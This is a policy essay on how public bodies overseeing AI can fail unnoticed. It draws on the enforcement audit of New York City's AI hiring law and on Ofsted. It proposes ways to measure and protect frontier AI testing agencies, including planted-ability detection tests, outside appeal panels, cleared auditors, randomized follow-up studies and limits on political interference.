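Public bodies that oversee AI can perform badly without anyone noticing. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best documented case. Since July 2023, employers that rely on automated tools to screen applicants have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

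Few employers seem to have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%). A wider search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found 116 public audits by early November 2024.

We can't determine from these counts how many employers broke the law. Some employers don't use such tools, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. An employer that posts nothing may be exempt, mistaken or hiding something, and an outsider can't tell which.

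New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies across the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

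The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the data and the auditors' independence.

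The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already posted audits, so it was checking some of the employers most likely to comply. An employer that ignored the law had little to fear unless somebody complained, and the hotline misdirected most of the test complaints.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though an agency that doesn't look for violations is unlikely to find such evidence. The department declined to study why it got so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

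Even accepted recommendations need a follow-up. The Comptroller also audited the city's own use of AI in 2023, and Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that three years later the city had only partly carried out the recommendations.

### Count mistakes as well as tests

The Comptroller could recheck the department's work because the bias audits were public. Much of what frontier AI agencies handle is confidential, so they could easily end up like Ofsted, which could tell Parliament how many schools it had visited but not how often its grades were wrong.

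A testing body can miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm. To measure how often it misses one, outsiders could secretly train a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability into 20 models and count how many the testers find. If they find 16, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The outsiders should also include some unaltered models to measure false alarms.

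Such a test can use open models, so it needs no developer's permission. Publishing the rate also wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The main weakness is that a planted ability may be easier to find than a real one.

Illinois and California mostly read documents, so they need a different check. A second official could review a random sample of files without seeing the first official's conclusions. Illinois could put the results in its yearly report without changing the law. With so few developers, one year's error rate might reveal which company it concerned, so the agency may need to combine results from several years.

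### Appeals that outsiders decide

Ofsted judged complaints about its own grades and hardly ever changed one. A wrong finding by an AI body could do far more harm to a company than a wrong grade does to a school, if it delayed the release of a major model. Under the US framework, a company also can't read the rule that officials apply, so it would struggle to argue that they had misapplied it.

As with school grades, a small outside panel could order a new test by a different team. Its members would need security clearances and would have to finish within weeks. Durand Academy waited two years for its final court ruling, and a developer may release half a dozen major models in that time. If the suspected danger is serious, any restriction should stay in place until the panel decides.

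A right of appeal may help the testers where testing is voluntary, because a company that disagrees with them can object without withdrawing its cooperation. Like schools, companies will appeal only against harsh findings, so the panel should also reopen some favourable findings at random and hear from employees who think the testers were too lenient.

It will be hard to find neutral members for such a panel because the field is small. *Trust but Verify* had 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out in November 2026, one had joined California's emergency office, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclosed these moves, and there is no sign that the moves affected the report.

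Banning moves between AI developers and public safety bodies would deprive those bodies of people who know how frontier models work. School inspection has the same problem, and Ofsted uses freelance inspectors who also run schools. Panel members and testers should declare past jobs, shares and job offers, and stay off cases that involve a recent or prospective employer. These declarations would not reveal a vague hope of being hired one day. To look for its effects, an auditor could check whether testers who later joined a company had treated it more gently than their colleagues had, though collecting enough cases would take years.

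### An auditor who can read the secret files

The need for secrecy can justify keeping some documents from the public, but not from every outsider. The US Government Accountability Office has staff with security clearances, and the UK's National Audit Office audits the intelligence agencies. A similar auditor could read the White House framework and, without publishing it, tell the public whether it sets a clear threshold, whether officials treated companies alike and whether anyone overruled the testers.

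This is harder to arrange in Illinois, where the emergency agency normally gets only redacted audit reports. Even a state auditor who read all the agency's files might see only the redacted versions. Legislators would have to let the auditor read a sample of the full reports, perhaps at the developers' offices.

Companies that cooperate voluntarily may share less if they know that another public body can read what they share. The British and American testers could reduce this risk by writing the auditor's access into every agreement, so that no company feels singled out. The public should know if a company still refuses.

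### Does the oversight change anything?

The UK government credits its institute with helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use. That may well be true, but we can't tell from it how many vulnerabilities the companies fixed or would have found anyway. Ofsted's claim that nearly all failing schools improved had the same problem, because some might have improved without inspection.

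Independent researchers could test whether the institute's follow-up leads companies to fix more weaknesses. Suppose the institute has reported 200 minor weaknesses to developers. It could follow up on a random 100 and wait three months before following up on the rest. If the companies fixed 70% of the first group and 50% of the second in that time, a study of this size would probably detect the difference. The institute should follow up on serious weaknesses immediately and leave them out of the experiment. A company could spoil the result by treating every report as urgent during the study, although this would also get weaknesses fixed sooner.

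A staggered start can also measure effects, but only for rules that cover many organisations. Local Law 144 would have been ideal. The city could have picked half of the 391 employers by lottery, written to them about their duties, and written to the other half six months later. Comparing the two halves would have had a good chance of detecting a rise in posted audits from 5% to 13%. Finding out whether hiring became fairer would have required a separate study.

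The few large developers in Illinois all start on the same date, but the agency could still introduce its own procedures in stages. For example, it could choose at random which audit recommendations to follow up first. Doing this by public draw would dispel any suspicion that officials had favoured one company.

Ministers may also cancel such a study if it seems likely to embarrass them. Legislators can make that harder by writing the study into the law and paying for it in advance. In Illinois, the developers' fees might cover the cost if research counts as part of administering the Act.

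### When review becomes political control

The US center already shows how oversight can turn into control. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

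ABC News reported a month later that the government had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings to suit the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right, in which case a more powerful center would need more protection from interference.

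Protect Democracy also accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies and playing them off against one another. The group is suing the government, so it is not neutral, but officials will struggle to dispel such suspicions while the rules are secret.

Politicians should set a public AI safety body's budget, decide which risks matter most and question its director in public, but they should not be able to change a test result or quietly withhold it. English ministers have a lot of influence over Ofsted, but they don't set a school's grade.

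One safeguard would be to publish every finding after 90 days unless a named official gives a written reason for withholding it, and to let an auditor check those reasons. The June order to pause the center's reports would then have needed a separate justification for each report. Some findings would still stay secret. Senator Budd's office noted that an executive order the same month set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The auditor could still tell Congress how many findings officials had withheld and whether the companies concerned had anything in common.

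Legislators can interfere too. If a committee summons the testers after every result it dislikes, the testers will learn to avoid such results. An auditor who examines a random sample of cases each year is harder to influence, particularly if the auditor's job is secure. The head of the Government Accountability Office, for example, serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can expect to stay in office.
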